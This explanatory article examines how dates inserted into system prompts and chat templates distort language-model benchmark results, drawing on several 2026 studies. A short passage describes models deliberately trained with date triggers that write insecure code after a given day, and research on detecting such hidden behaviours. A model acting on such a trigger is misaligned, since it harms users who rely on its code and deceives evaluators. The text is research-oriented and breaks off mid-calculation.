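# The current date in system prompts as a confound in evaluating language models

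## Where the date in a prompt comes from

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build assistants on these models, and researchers test the models by scoring their answers to fixed sets of questions. In both settings, software places other text before the question, often including the current date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, and Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, changed only the date and found that models answered some test questions differently, even though the questions had nothing to do with dates. The date may differ between a test and the product people use, or between tests run on different days, so it can distort comparisons that an evaluator assumes are fair.

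The system prompt is the text that a provider or developer places before the conversation. Chatbot users rarely see it. It may specify which product the model is running in, what tone to take and what to refuse. It may also contain a date line, which is the text that states the current date, regardless of who added it. The model has no clock. Its knowledge comes from training data that ends at some point, called the knowledge cutoff, and nothing in the finished model records how much time has passed since then.

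### From the keyboard to the model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot app how many days are left in the year. The app's operator puts a system prompt containing the day's date before the question and sends both to the provider's server, where the provider may add text of its own. The request is still a list of separate messages, each labeled with its source, and code must convert it into the single continuous text that the model takes as input. Open models, which anyone can download, come with this code, called a chat template. The template writes out the messages in order, puts special markers between them, and sometimes adds lines that no one earlier in the process requested, which can include a date. The result is the rendered prompt, the complete text the model receives. The user's question is near the end, and the model can count the days only because a date appears earlier in the prompt.

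Evaluators usually bypass the consumer app, so their prompts lack anything the app would have added. Their standard tool is an evaluation harness, software that sends test items to a model and scores the answers. If the model runs on its owner's servers, the harness reaches it through an API, the interface developers use to send requests. If the model is open, the harness can run it on the evaluator's own machine. The request then bypasses the provider's server too, and only the template can add anything to it.

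The same model can receive the same question with today's date, an old date, or no date above it, depending on how the question is sent.

### The consumer app

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, went through the May 2025 prompts in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025). The second line read "The current date is", followed by a placeholder that the app replaces with the real date at the start of a conversation. Willison remarked that almost every provider's models had an opening like this.

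The placeholder has since moved. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found it only once in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a few lines from the end. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the version of 9 November 2026 has it in the paragraph on the knowledge cutoff, where the model is told to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the inserted date. Willison thought the late position made sense for caching. Providers store the processed opening of a prompt and reuse it for later requests that begin with the same words, so a date in the second line would invalidate the stored copy every day.

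Anthropic also rewrote *System prompts*, the page that introduces these prompts. An older wording gave the current date as its example of the up-to-date information a prompt supplies, while the newer wording gives the company's current models and products instead. The November prompt still states the date, so the edit does not mean that the apps had stopped supplying it.

Anthropic publishes only part of the prompt text that its apps send. According to the newer page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt doesn't mention, the model described further blocks of text on tools, memory and search that follow the core prompt. Both wordings of the page say that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API,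 so an evaluation harness that calls Claude through the API does not inherit the app's date line.

### The provider's server

A prompt can contain a date even when it is sent through the API instead of the app. On 15 August 2025, Willison sent OpenAI's GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API with no system prompt, and the model replied with that day's date, 2025-08-15 (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025). When he repeated the request with a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French. The model had received his system prompt in addition to whatever supplied the date.

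A model cannot learn from training what day someone will call it, so replies like these are good evidence that the text it received included a date. The evidence for the hidden prompt's exact wording is weaker. Willison shared a version that another user had extracted from the model, with the date as its first line, but could not confirm it. A developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum that month, *TO OPENAI*, quotes much the same text with a knowledge-cutoff line above the date.

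Dates can also be added to the prompts of open models. The default template of Qwen3, an open model, contains no date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a widely used API service for accessing models, with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access, and asked what day it was. The model correctly answered 10 July 2026 and attributed the answer to the context it had received. A server between the caller and the model had added the date. An evaluator can therefore rely on Qwen3's default template to rule out an added date when running the model locally, but not when calling it through a service like OpenRouter.

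Whether a given provider adds a date to API calls today depends on the model and sometimes on the options in the request. OpenAI has left the longest trail:

- In early December 2025, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with an empty system prompt, and the model could still give the date.
- In February 2026 a developer who needed a test frozen in time told several models to behave as though it were 6 February. As the forum post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* records, GPT-5 mini replied that a system message gave the date as 12 February.
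- Users in a thread on GPT-5.4, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, describe an always-on system prompt that holds a cutoff and the current date. The model version they discuss is from 5 March 2026.
- OpenAI then put the practice into its documentation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, an undated guide to the model that followed GPT-5.4, advises developers to drop the current date from their prompts because the model already has it in UTC, the reference time from which the world's time zones count.
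- On 13 August 2026 a developer in Bogotá tested GPT-5.6 Luna late in the evening, when it was already the 14th in UTC. According to *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, the model gave the developer's own date until the request included OpenAI's web search tool. It then gave the UTC date, although it had not run a search.

There is no comparable statement for the GPT-6 family. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers prompting and migration at length but doesn't mention the current date, and evaluators should not assume that the advice for GPT-5.5 also applies to GPT-6.

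By contrast, limited evidence suggests that Anthropic's API does not add a date. The company says that updates to its app prompts do not apply to the API. In a small test in May 2025, Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API what model it was and got a vaguer answer than the app's prompt would have produced, which shows that the app's prompt was absent. Willison did not ask for the date, so the server may still add a date line of its own.

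The only evidence about Google's API is the forum test of February 2026. Two preview versions of Gemini 3 gave the developer's date and reported no conflict, as one would expect if Google adds no date. But a model that read two dates and followed the developer's could give the same reply. GPT-5.2 also reported no ambiguity in that test. A model that repeats the date it was given provides very little evidence about the rest of its prompt, compared with one that gives the right date without being told it by the developer.

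### Why providers add a date

The simplest reason to include the date in a system prompt is that an assistant without it fails at ordinary requests. In September 2024, a user of Duo Chat, the assistant in GitLab's software development platform, found that it could not give the current date or count the days until another date. The bug report, *Duo Chat does not know the current date*, attributes the fault to the lack of a date in the system prompt and cites Anthropic's July 2024 prompt as an example of how to supply one.

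The current date also lets a model work out whether its knowledge is two months or two years old, which it can't do from the knowledge cutoff alone. It can then treat a question about the current head of a government with suitable caution.

None of this explains why a provider would add the current date to API calls, where developers write their own prompts. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, OpenAI explained why it had been adding a similar sentence, stating the knowledge cutoff, to requests for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It said the model was more likely to make mistakes about the past year's events without the sentence. OpenAI normally wanted developers to have full control over what the model sees, but here it preferred that things "just work" rather than documenting the problem and hoping every developer read the documentation.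 The same reasoning applies to adding the current date.

Developers who already handled dates carefully objected. The August 2025 complaint about GPT-5 was that a server's date is wrong for customers in other time zones, and that a line which changes at midnight UTC invalidates everyone's cached prompts at once. A changing date is useful in products that should follow the calendar, but it is also a problem for anyone running tests, because an experiment should stay the same from day to day.

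### The chat template

Evaluators can read the template code of open models. Zahran and colleagues examined the templates of six models and found a date in every one, though the rules for the date differ between models.

| Model | Source of the date | Written as | Knowledge cutoff printed just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | The machine's clock | 14 Jul 2026 | December 2023 |
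| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | The caller; otherwise always 26 Jul 2024 | 14 Jul 2026 | December 2023 |
| SmolLM3 3B (Hugging Face) | The machine's clock | 14 June 2026 | June 2025 |
| gpt-oss 20B (OpenAI) | The machine's clock | 2026-06-17 | 2024-06 |
| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | The machine's clock, if the caller supplies no system message | July 14, 2026 | April 2024 |
| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral) | The machine's clock, if the caller supplies no system message | 2026-06-17 | 2023-10-01 |

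When the date comes from the clock, the template looks it up automatically each time it formats a request. An evaluator who runs the same script on two different days therefore sends two different prompts, even if the model and questions are the same.

Llama 3.1 is the exception. Its template has a slot for a date and prints 26 July 2024 if the calling software leaves the slot empty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list Llama 3.1 among the models whose templates insert the current date automatically, but according to Zahran and colleagues' closer reading of the code, that happens only when the software serving the model supplies it.

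Granite and Mistral include the date in a default system message. Any system message from the caller, even "answer with a single letter", replaces the default and so removes the date. In SmolLM3, a system message removes the date only if it contains a particular override command.

Llama 3.2's template reads the clock with a function that is missing from older releases of Transformers, the Hugging Face software library that many harnesses use to run open models. With those releases, the template falls back to 26 July 2024, as Llama 3.1's does. Among 16 conference papers that used models with clock-reading templates, Zahran and colleagues found one whose published code specifies a release that old.

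One of their examples shows how little the prompts for two days differ. It uses Llama 3.2 3B and a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Part of the rendered prompt | 10 February 2025 | 12 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff line | Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023 | Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023 |
| Date line | Today Date: 10 Feb 2025 | Today Date: 12 Feb 2025 |
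| User's message | Find all zeros of x² + 1 in Z₂, with four options | Find all zeros of x² + 1 in Z₂, with four options |

Z₂ is arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 equals 0, so x = 1 is a zero of the expression. With 12 February as the date, the model worked this out and chose the right option. With 10 February, it computed 1² + 1 = 2, treated the result as nonzero, concluded that there were no zeros, and chose the wrong option. The problem does not involve dates. This example illustrates the kind of change at issue, but it cannot show how often such changes happen or whether they affect the score on a whole test.

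### Five states a test can be in

The rendered prompt in a test can therefore contain no date. This was true of Duo Chat in 2024, and it is true of Qwen3 on a local machine and of Granite when the evaluator has written a system message.

A *live date* is the day of the request, filled in by an app, a server or a template. It can change during a run, since a test that continues past midnight will send its later questions with the next day's date. When the change happens depends on what fills in the date. OpenAI's documented date follows UTC, while a template uses the clock of the machine that formats the request.

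A *fixed date* is a date line that the evaluator sets to a constant, so that reruns use the same prompt. Zahran and colleagues fixed the date at 14 July 2026 for Llama 3.1. None of the eleven harnesses and leaderboards they audited fixes the date by default, so evaluators have to do it themselves.

A *stale fallback date* is also constant, but nobody running the test chose it. Zahran and colleagues found one in the Llama 3.2 3B logs from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The prompts were dated 26 July 2024, but the run took place on 27 September 2024. That gap was two months, and it would be more than two years if someone repeated the test with the same fallback today.

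The remaining state is *two conflicting dates*, which occurs when one part of the chain adds a date to a prompt where the developer or evaluator has already written a different one. GPT-5 mini received two dates six days apart in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna also received conflicting dates in August, once the search tool was attached. A harness can also cause the conflict. OpenAI's simple-evals writes 1 April 2024 into two of its ready-made system prompts, and if the server behind the API adds a live date, the prompt will contain both.

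## What it means for the date to be a confound

Suppose a company finds that its assistant refused 4% of requests in March and 9% in October. The prompts included the current date, so the date line changed between the two measurements. But by October the company may also have rewritten the app's system prompt, attached a search tool and moved to a newer version of the model, and people may have been asking for different things. Nobody can tell from the two refusal rates alone whether the words "12 October" in the prompt made any difference.

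### The date effect

Let Y(d, s, m) be any score of a model's behaviour on a fixed set of questions, such as the share of requests it refuses. The date line is d, the setup is s (everything else around the questions, such as the app's prompt and tools), and the model version is m. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of notation, in which Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if a developer set some part of a system, such as its prompt template, to a.

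The date effect is the change in Y when only the date line changes:

date effect = Y(d₁, s, m) − Y(d₀, s, m)

The baseline d₀ can be another date or no date. The calendar day does not appear in the formula because it can affect the answers only through the date line, the rest of the setup, the model version or the questions. An evaluator who types "12 October" into a prompt in March can measure the effect of that date line without waiting for October.

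The size of the date effect depends on the choice of Y. Suppose a new date line turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right on a test of 100 questions. The effect on the total score is zero, even though ten answers changed. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999) make the general point in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* that a treatment can affect every individual without changing the average.

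### When the calendar day is a confounder

In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) define confounding as the bias that arises when a treatment and an outcome share a cause. One of their examples is the effect of working as a firefighter on the risk of death. Physically fit people are more likely to be firefighters and less likely to die, so a plain comparison of death rates makes the job look safer than it is. Frauen and colleagues give an example involving language models. If a company sends its harder questions to its larger model, that model can look worse in the logs than the smaller one.

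The strict definition of a confounder follows from this. A third variable L is a confounder of the effect of a treatment A on an outcome Y if data on all three are enough to work out that effect, but data on A and Y alone are not. In the firefighter example, L is fitness.

Under an older definition, L only had to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome and not lie on the causal path between them. Hernán and Robins reject this definition because some variables meet it even though adjusting for them creates bias where there was none. In *On the Definition of a Confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) noted that the field had an agreed formal definition of "confounding" but none of "confounder", and compared six candidates. They settled on a definition close to the one above, in which a confounder belongs to some set of variables that together remove the confounding but would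 not if any were left out.

In the March and October example, the treatment is the date line and the outcome is the refusal rate. The calendar day sets the date line. It also brings model updates and new users, which change the refusal rate by a route that does not go through the date line:

date line ← calendar day → model version, users → refusals

So the calendar day is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and it confounds the comparison.

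Analysts usually deal with confounding by comparing like with like, for example firefighters with equally fit people in other jobs. They can't do this for the calendar day when the prompt uses a live date, because every request on 12 October carries that date (leaving aside time zones), and the logs contain no requests from that day with a March date for comparison. They can instead compare two days with the same model version, the same setup and similar requests, which holds fixed the things through which the calendar day could affect the results. A better option is for an evaluator to set the date line by hand. The calendar day then no longer determines the date in the prompt, which removes this source of confounding, as random assignment of treatments does in a medical trial.

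Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did both kinds of study. For nine open models, they wrote each date into otherwise identical prompts, so any differences between dates were caused by the date. For GPT-5.1, they relied on the live date that OpenAI's server added and ran their tests over one week in December 2025. They ran every test twice on each date and got identical scores each time, which is good evidence that the differences between days were not random. But the repeats can't rule out a change to OpenAI's servers between days. The date is still the most likely cause, because the named model version stayed the same all week and the open models show similar behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than for the open models.

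The date line can also be the confounder itself. Suppose an evaluator tests an old model in March and its successor in October, with a live date in both prompts, to find out which is better. The treatment is now the model version. The calendar day determines both which version is tested and which date appears in its prompt, and that date may affect the score. Fixing the date removes this source of confounding. A variable is a confounder only relative to a particular question, so the claim that "the date is a confound" is incomplete unless it specifies the effect being measured.

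### Testing a different condition

Suppose an evaluator finds a refusal rate of 4% on the bare API, with no system prompt and so no date, and reports it as the app's refusal rate. The evaluator measured Y(no date, bare API, m) but made a claim about Y(today's date, app, m). This isn't confounding, because the evaluator did not try to estimate the effect of anything.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, use the term "context validity" for whether a measurement made in one environment holds in another. They compare chatbot apps with APIs, which can differ in many ways, including the hidden system prompt, the tools, personalization and the version of the model that a provider picks for a given request. The researchers sent each question to the app and the API within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to fall in between.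 This kept the calendar day constant, but the app's prompt may still have carried a date that the API request lacked.

A study can have one fault without the other. For example, an evaluator who changes only the date on the bare API gets an unconfounded estimate of the date's effect there, but that effect may not hold in the app. Asking more questions fixes neither fault, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

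### Four cells instead of two

Both faults can occur when an evaluator tries to measure the date's effect by comparing the app, which has a date in its prompt, with the bare API, which has none. The choice between app and API determines whether the prompt contains a date, but it also affects refusals through the app's other instructions and tools, so it is a confounder for the date's effect. Greenland and colleagues describe another sense of confounding, from experimental design, that also applies here, in which two factors are confounded when a study's design cannot separate their effects.

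*From Prompts to Constructs*, a 2025 paper on using language models in psychology, describes a study with a similar confound. The study prompted simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and simulated American subjects in English, so any difference between the groups could have come from the culture or the language. The remedy is to test every combination of the two factors. For the date, that means testing each of the two setups with and without a date.

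The refusal rates in the three tables below are invented. In each table, the evaluator has results only for the bare API without a date and the app with a date.

**Invented example 1: a false date effect**

| Setup | No date | With date | Date effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| App | 11% | 12% | 1 point |

The evaluator sees 4% and 12% and concludes that the date adds 8 percentage points. In fact it adds 1. Greenland and colleagues split an observed difference into the true effect plus a bias, and the same arithmetic works here:

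12 − 4 = (12 − 11) + (11 − 4) = 1 + 7

The 1 is the effect of the date in the app, and the 7 is the effect of the rest of the app's setup when neither prompt has a date.

**Invented example 2: a hidden date effect**

| Setup | No date | With date | Date effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| App | 4% | 10% | 6 points |

This time the date adds 6 points to the refusal rate in either setup, but the app's other instructions lower it by 6 points. The evaluator sees 10% in both places, because 10 − 10 = (10 − 4) + (4 − 10) = 6 − 6, and wrongly concludes that the date has no effect. An exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but a partial one would also make the date effect look smaller than it is.

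**Invented example 3: an interaction**

| Setup | No date | With date | Date effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
| App | 4% | 10% | 6 points |

In this case, the date affects the model's answers only in the app. Perhaps the app's prompt tells the model to decline questions about anything after its knowledge cutoff, and the model applies that instruction more widely when the date shows how long ago the cutoff was. An evaluator who tests the model with and without the date through the API, without the app's prompt, will find no effect, however many questions the test contains.

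Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In this table the date effect is 6 points in the app and 0 on the bare API, so the factors interact. In the first two tables the date effect is the same in both rows, so they don't. That conclusion depends on measuring effects as differences, which Hernán and Robins call the additive scale. If effects are measured as ratios, the factors in the first table do interact, because a rise from 4% to 5% increases refusals by a quarter and a rise from 11% to 12% increases them by only an eleventh. A claim that two factors interact should therefore come with its scale, which here and below is percentage points.

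In the third example, the app and the bare API differ by 6 points, which happens to be the correct date effect for the app. But the evaluator can't know that, because the same 4% and 10% would appear if the date had no effect and the app's other instructions added all 6 points.

An outside evaluator can usually fill three of the four cells, because adding a date to an API request is easy but only the provider can remove the date from the app. With only three cells, the evaluator has to assume that the date has the same effect in the app as on the API. That assumption is right in the first two examples and wrong in the third. The evaluator may also mislabel the "no date" cell, since some servers add a date that the evaluator never wrote.

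Even with results from all four cells, we can't tell which part of the app matters. "App" stands for a bundle of instructions, tools and settings, and perhaps only one sentence in its prompt interacts with the date. Finding that sentence would take further tests that change one part at a time.

### Noise

Models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers on different runs. Small numerical differences in how a server processes requests can also change answers. If an evaluator sends 100 requests with a date and 100 without, refusal rates of 5% and 4% differ by only one refusal, which could easily be due to chance.

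With enough questions and repeats, an estimate affected only by noise settles on the true date effect, while a confounded estimate settles on the wrong number. Rerunning the test with nothing changed shows whether there is noise. When Zahran and colleagues repeated a run with the same date in their main tests, they got exactly the same text, so any difference between two dates in those tests is due to the date.

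In another test, they measured how often two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, switched between refusing and answering harmless requests that look harmful. Changing the date to another between 2024 and 2026 changed 10–14% of the outcomes. Keeping the date and changing only how the requests were batched together changed 8–9%. Without this check, a reader would have blamed the date for instability that mostly occurred even when the date stayed the same.

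### Three kinds of dependence

A real date effect is not necessarily a fault. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a model is sensitive to a feature of a prompt from the question of whether it should be, and its statistical tests address only the first question. For dates, it helps to distinguish three kinds of dependence.

*Legitimate dependence* means that the right answer changes with the date, and the model's answer changes with it. For example, if a country has elected a new president, the model should name a different president when the date in the system prompt is after the handover than when it is before.

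*Incidental sensitivity* means that the model's answer changes with the date even though the right answer stays the same, and no rule connects the change to time. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's answer to an algebra question changed with the date.

*Trigger-like dependence* means that the model follows a different policy when the date meets some condition, such as falling after a given day, even though the right behaviour stays the same. For example, a model might write secure code until the end of 2026 and insecure code from then on. Researchers have deliberately trained models to behave this way.

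Editing the date changes both the prompt's information about time and the exact characters the model reads, so incidental sensitivity is easy to mistake for a response to the date's meaning. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, but harmless rewording changed it 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. Date effects need the same comparison. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reworded the system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, its scores varied about as much as they did across dates. They also found that a date that raised one model's score was no more likely than chance to raise another's. Both results suggest that those models were reacting to the changed text and hardly at all to the date's meaning.

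Trigger-like dependence should leave a different pattern. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes models trained to misbehave only under a specific condition. Their training included near misses, which almost meet the condition but get ordinary answers. For a date trigger, the natural near miss is the day before. A model with such a trigger should behave normally on that day, then change in the same direction across many questions on the trigger date. One of the trained models showed a political slant only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. If a date trigger also needed a second condition, such as a tool found only in the app, the results would look like the third invented table.

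The borders between these kinds are less tidy than the definitions.

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged most of its provinces, cutting their number from 63 to 34. Someone who now asks which province an address is in presumably wants the current one, even though the question doesn't mention a date. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) put such questions to models that knew about the reform. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for at least 68% of the addresses. For most models, putting the date in the question itself worked better. Because the question has an implied "now", a model that knows about the reform should use the date line to answer it. This dependence on the date is legitimate rather than incidental, so a date effect near zero is a failure. An evaluator who classified these as timeless geography questions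 would have counted it as a success.

**Incidental or trigger-like?** Zahran and colleagues also used an algorithm to search dates of any year for the ones that changed a model's output most. Under a date in the year 3846, Llama 3.1 8B refused many ordinary test questions, often remarking on the gap between that year and its knowledge cutoff. This is closer to incidental sensitivity than to a trigger, because the refusals depend more on the exact date string than on any rule about time. If the model had a policy of refusing when the date is absurd, other absurd dates should have had a similar effect, but when the researchers kept the day at 14 July and varied the year from 1 to 9999, no year reduced accuracy nearly as much. A trigger doesn't have to be deliberate. Nobody had planted one here, but the refusals would still have been trigger-like if they had begun at a certain year and continued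 through every later one.

Suppose a bank's system prompt tells its assistant to stop recommending a certain savings account from 1 July. The assistant recommends the account on 30 June and refuses to on 1 July. A hidden trigger would produce the same abrupt change, and testing with different dates would not tell the two apart. The difference is that the bank wrote the rule down and wanted it followed. To classify such a change as legitimate or trigger-like, an evaluator needs to know what the developer intended as well as what the model did.

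## How much an irrelevant date changes benchmark results

A model's answer to a question shouldn't depend on the date in its system prompt if the right answer never changes. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested this on benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. In both, changing the date changed some of every model's answers. The effect on total scores is less clear because the published figures for ordinary dates range from a fraction of a point to 24 points, mostly due to what the researchers chose to measure.

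### A year of dates

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), varying the date in the prompt across the days of 2024. Each date line consisted of "Current date:" followed by the day.

The researchers used six datasets. Three are multiple choice: MMLU, the harder science test GPQA, and the school science test ARC-Challenge. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, HumanEval asks for short Python functions, and the sixth dataset tests translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech. They had GPT-OSS 120B, one of the nine models, check every question for an answer that depended on the date, and it flagged none.

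| Task | Best-to-worst gap, average over models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2.5 points | 6 points |
| GSM8K | 7.75 points | 14 points |
| HumanEval | 4.8 points | 7 points |

Each gap is the difference between a model's scores on its best and worst dates. The largest gap in translation quality was 2.84 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

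Including a date in the prompt did not by itself raise or lower scores. On the multiple-choice tests, every model's score without a date fell within the range of its scores with one. The dates that produced high or low scores differed between models, so no single date was best for all of them.

Because the date affects each model's score independently, it can reorder a ranking even when every model gets the same date. On ARC-Challenge without a date, six of the nine models scored between 92.0% and 94.2%, and two of them were only 0.1 points apart. If a new date raised the lower of those two scores by half a point and reduced the other by half a point, the two models would swap ranks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found such reorderings, which matter for any leaderboard that ranks models by small differences.

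The answers that changed were mostly ones the model had been unsure of. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same on every date, and 42% to answers that changed. If a model gives 41% to B and 40% to C, a very small shift in probability is enough to change its answer. This also explains why results changed less on ARC-Challenge, where the models were more accurate, than on the other tests. Low confidence is not a reliable warning in every model, since Gemma 3 4B gave an average probability of 89% to answers that changed.

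Putting worked examples before the question did not reduce the models' sensitivity, and asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer increased it. This is probably because a small difference has more chances to cause an error in a long answer. Once a model has written a wrong intermediate result, the later steps tend to build on it.

For the written answers on GSM8K, HumanEval and the step-by-step questions, the models chose their words partly at random, using a fixed seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable. Running the same date twice gave identical text. But a new date slightly changes the probability of each word, so the same seed can pick a different word, and the rest of the answer can then change too, much as it would with a new seed. Changing only the seed would therefore produce some of the gap seen between dates.

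If a model solves 90% of the problems, random word choice could make its score vary with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of up to roughly 2.3 points on HumanEval's 164 problems and 0.8 points on GSM8K's 1,319. A gap of 4.8 points between the best and worst of many dates would therefore be unremarkable on HumanEval, but a gap of 7.75 points on GSM8K is too large to attribute to random word choice alone. The GSM8K result is thus the stronger evidence that the date itself changes scores on written answers.

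### Why an ordinary day's difference is smaller

Evaluators are more likely to run a test on one day and rerun it on another, without knowing whether either date gives an unusually high score. Few will compare a model's best day of the year with its worst.

Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU shows the difference. Its accuracy is about 67%, and the standard deviation of its scores across dates is 0.78% of that figure, or about 0.5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two dates picked at random differ on average by

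2σ/√π ≈ 1.13 × 0.52 ≈ 0.6 points

The shape of the distribution hardly matters here, because evenly spread scores would give a factor of 1.15 instead of 1.13. The reported gap between the best and worst scores for the same model and test is 2.1 points, more than three times as large.

The gap is larger because more dates were tested, and each additional date is another chance to draw an extreme score. For seven dates picked at random, the same bell curve gives an expected gap of about 1.4 points between the highest and lowest scores, with no change in the model's sensitivity to the date.

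Zahran and colleagues found the same thing when they tested six models on four benchmarks. The median change in score between two dates from 2024 to 2026 was 2.3 points. The median gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 14 or 15 such dates was 6.2 points.

The larger figure shows how much a developer could gain by trying many dates and reporting the best score, but it doesn't predict how much a score will change when someone reruns a test on another day.

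It also helps to convert points into questions.

| Test | Items | One item is worth | Reported gap | Gap in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 14,042 | 0.007 points | 2.1 points, best to worst | about 295 |
| GSM8K, average of models | 1,319 | 0.08 points | 7.75 points, best to worst | about 102 |
| HumanEval, average of models | 164 | 0.6 points | 4.8 points, best to worst | about 8 |
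| Zahran and colleagues, each benchmark | 96 | 1.04 points | 2.3 points, two dates | about 2 |

The HumanEval gap amounts to eight programming problems, although it looks more than twice as large as the MMLU gap. The multiple-choice average of 2.5 points also combines tests of very different sizes. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, 2.5 points is five questions.

### Counting the answers that switch

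A total score hides changes that cancel. Churn is the share of test items that switch between correct and incorrect when one input changes. If a new date turns b right answers wrong and c wrong answers right on a test of n items, then

churn = (b + c)/n

loss in score = (b − c)/n

Zahran and colleagues focused on churn. They tested the six models whose templates insert a date, from Llama 3.2 3B to Mistral Small 24B. The benchmarks were GSM8K, HumanEval, a four-subject subset of MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as "use no commas". Each model answered 96 items from each benchmark and always chose the most likely next token, so its answers didn't depend on a random seed.

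The comparison covered nine plausible dates, meaning dates from 2024 to 2026 on which someone could really have run the test, which make 36 pairs. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the median churn between two plausible dates was 6.6%, and the highest was 23.7%.

The median churn between consecutive days, such as 10 and 11 February 2025, was 4.3%. When the date stayed fixed and only the batch size (the number of requests the computer processes together) changed from 32 to 8, it was 4.2%.

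| Model | Two plausible dates | Consecutive days | Batch size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

For the two Llama models, moving the date by one day switched about half as many items as moving it to another plausible date. For the other four, moving it by one day switched as many items as moving it by a year. The researchers traced the difference to which part of the date each model reacts to. They measured how far each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 shifted a model's word probabilities relative to a baseline date. In the Llama models, most of the variation that could be attributed to a single part of the date came from the month, which usually stays the same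 when the date moves by one day. January dates shifted Llama 3.2 3B's output five times as much as a typical date did. January is close to the December 2023 knowledge cutoff printed in the Llama template, but it is also far from the July baseline date, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Mistral and gpt-oss reacted more to the year.

SmolLM3 and gpt-oss have the highest churn in the table. Both write long reasoning before they answer and sometimes reach the output limit before finishing, which counts as a wrong answer. gpt-oss on IFEval has the largest gap between two plausible dates in the whole study, at 24 points. It gave no final answer in 28 of 96 attempts under its baseline date and in 42 under 2 February 2024. Much of the loss came from these missing answers, but an evaluator who saw only the score might conclude that the model had become worse at following instructions.

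One of the switched items asks whether the polynomial x² − 12 meets Eisenstein's criterion, a test that can show a polynomial has no factors with rational coefficients. Here the criterion needs a prime number that divides 12 but whose square does not. The prime 3 works, because 9 does not divide 12. Mistral found this and chose the right option when the prompt contained the date 10 February 2025. When the date was 25 November 2025, it wrongly accepted 2 as well as 3, then wrote that "the criterion requires a unique prime", which is false, and chose a wrong option. The answer does not mention the date, and a reader who saw only the November version would take the error for an ordinary gap in the model's algebra.

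### Does the date lower the score?

If a model loses 6 points when the date changes, the paired McNemar test can check whether the loss is larger than chance would produce. The test compares each question's results under the two dates and ignores questions whose result stayed the same.

Zahran and colleagues singled out the plausible dates that shifted Llama 3.2 3B's output most. Among these, the largest accuracy loss was on MMLU with the date 15 December 2024. Of 96 answers, eight went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so 10.4% changed between right and wrong, and accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points.

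If the date had no overall tendency to help or hurt, each of the ten switches would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, is

2 × (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.11

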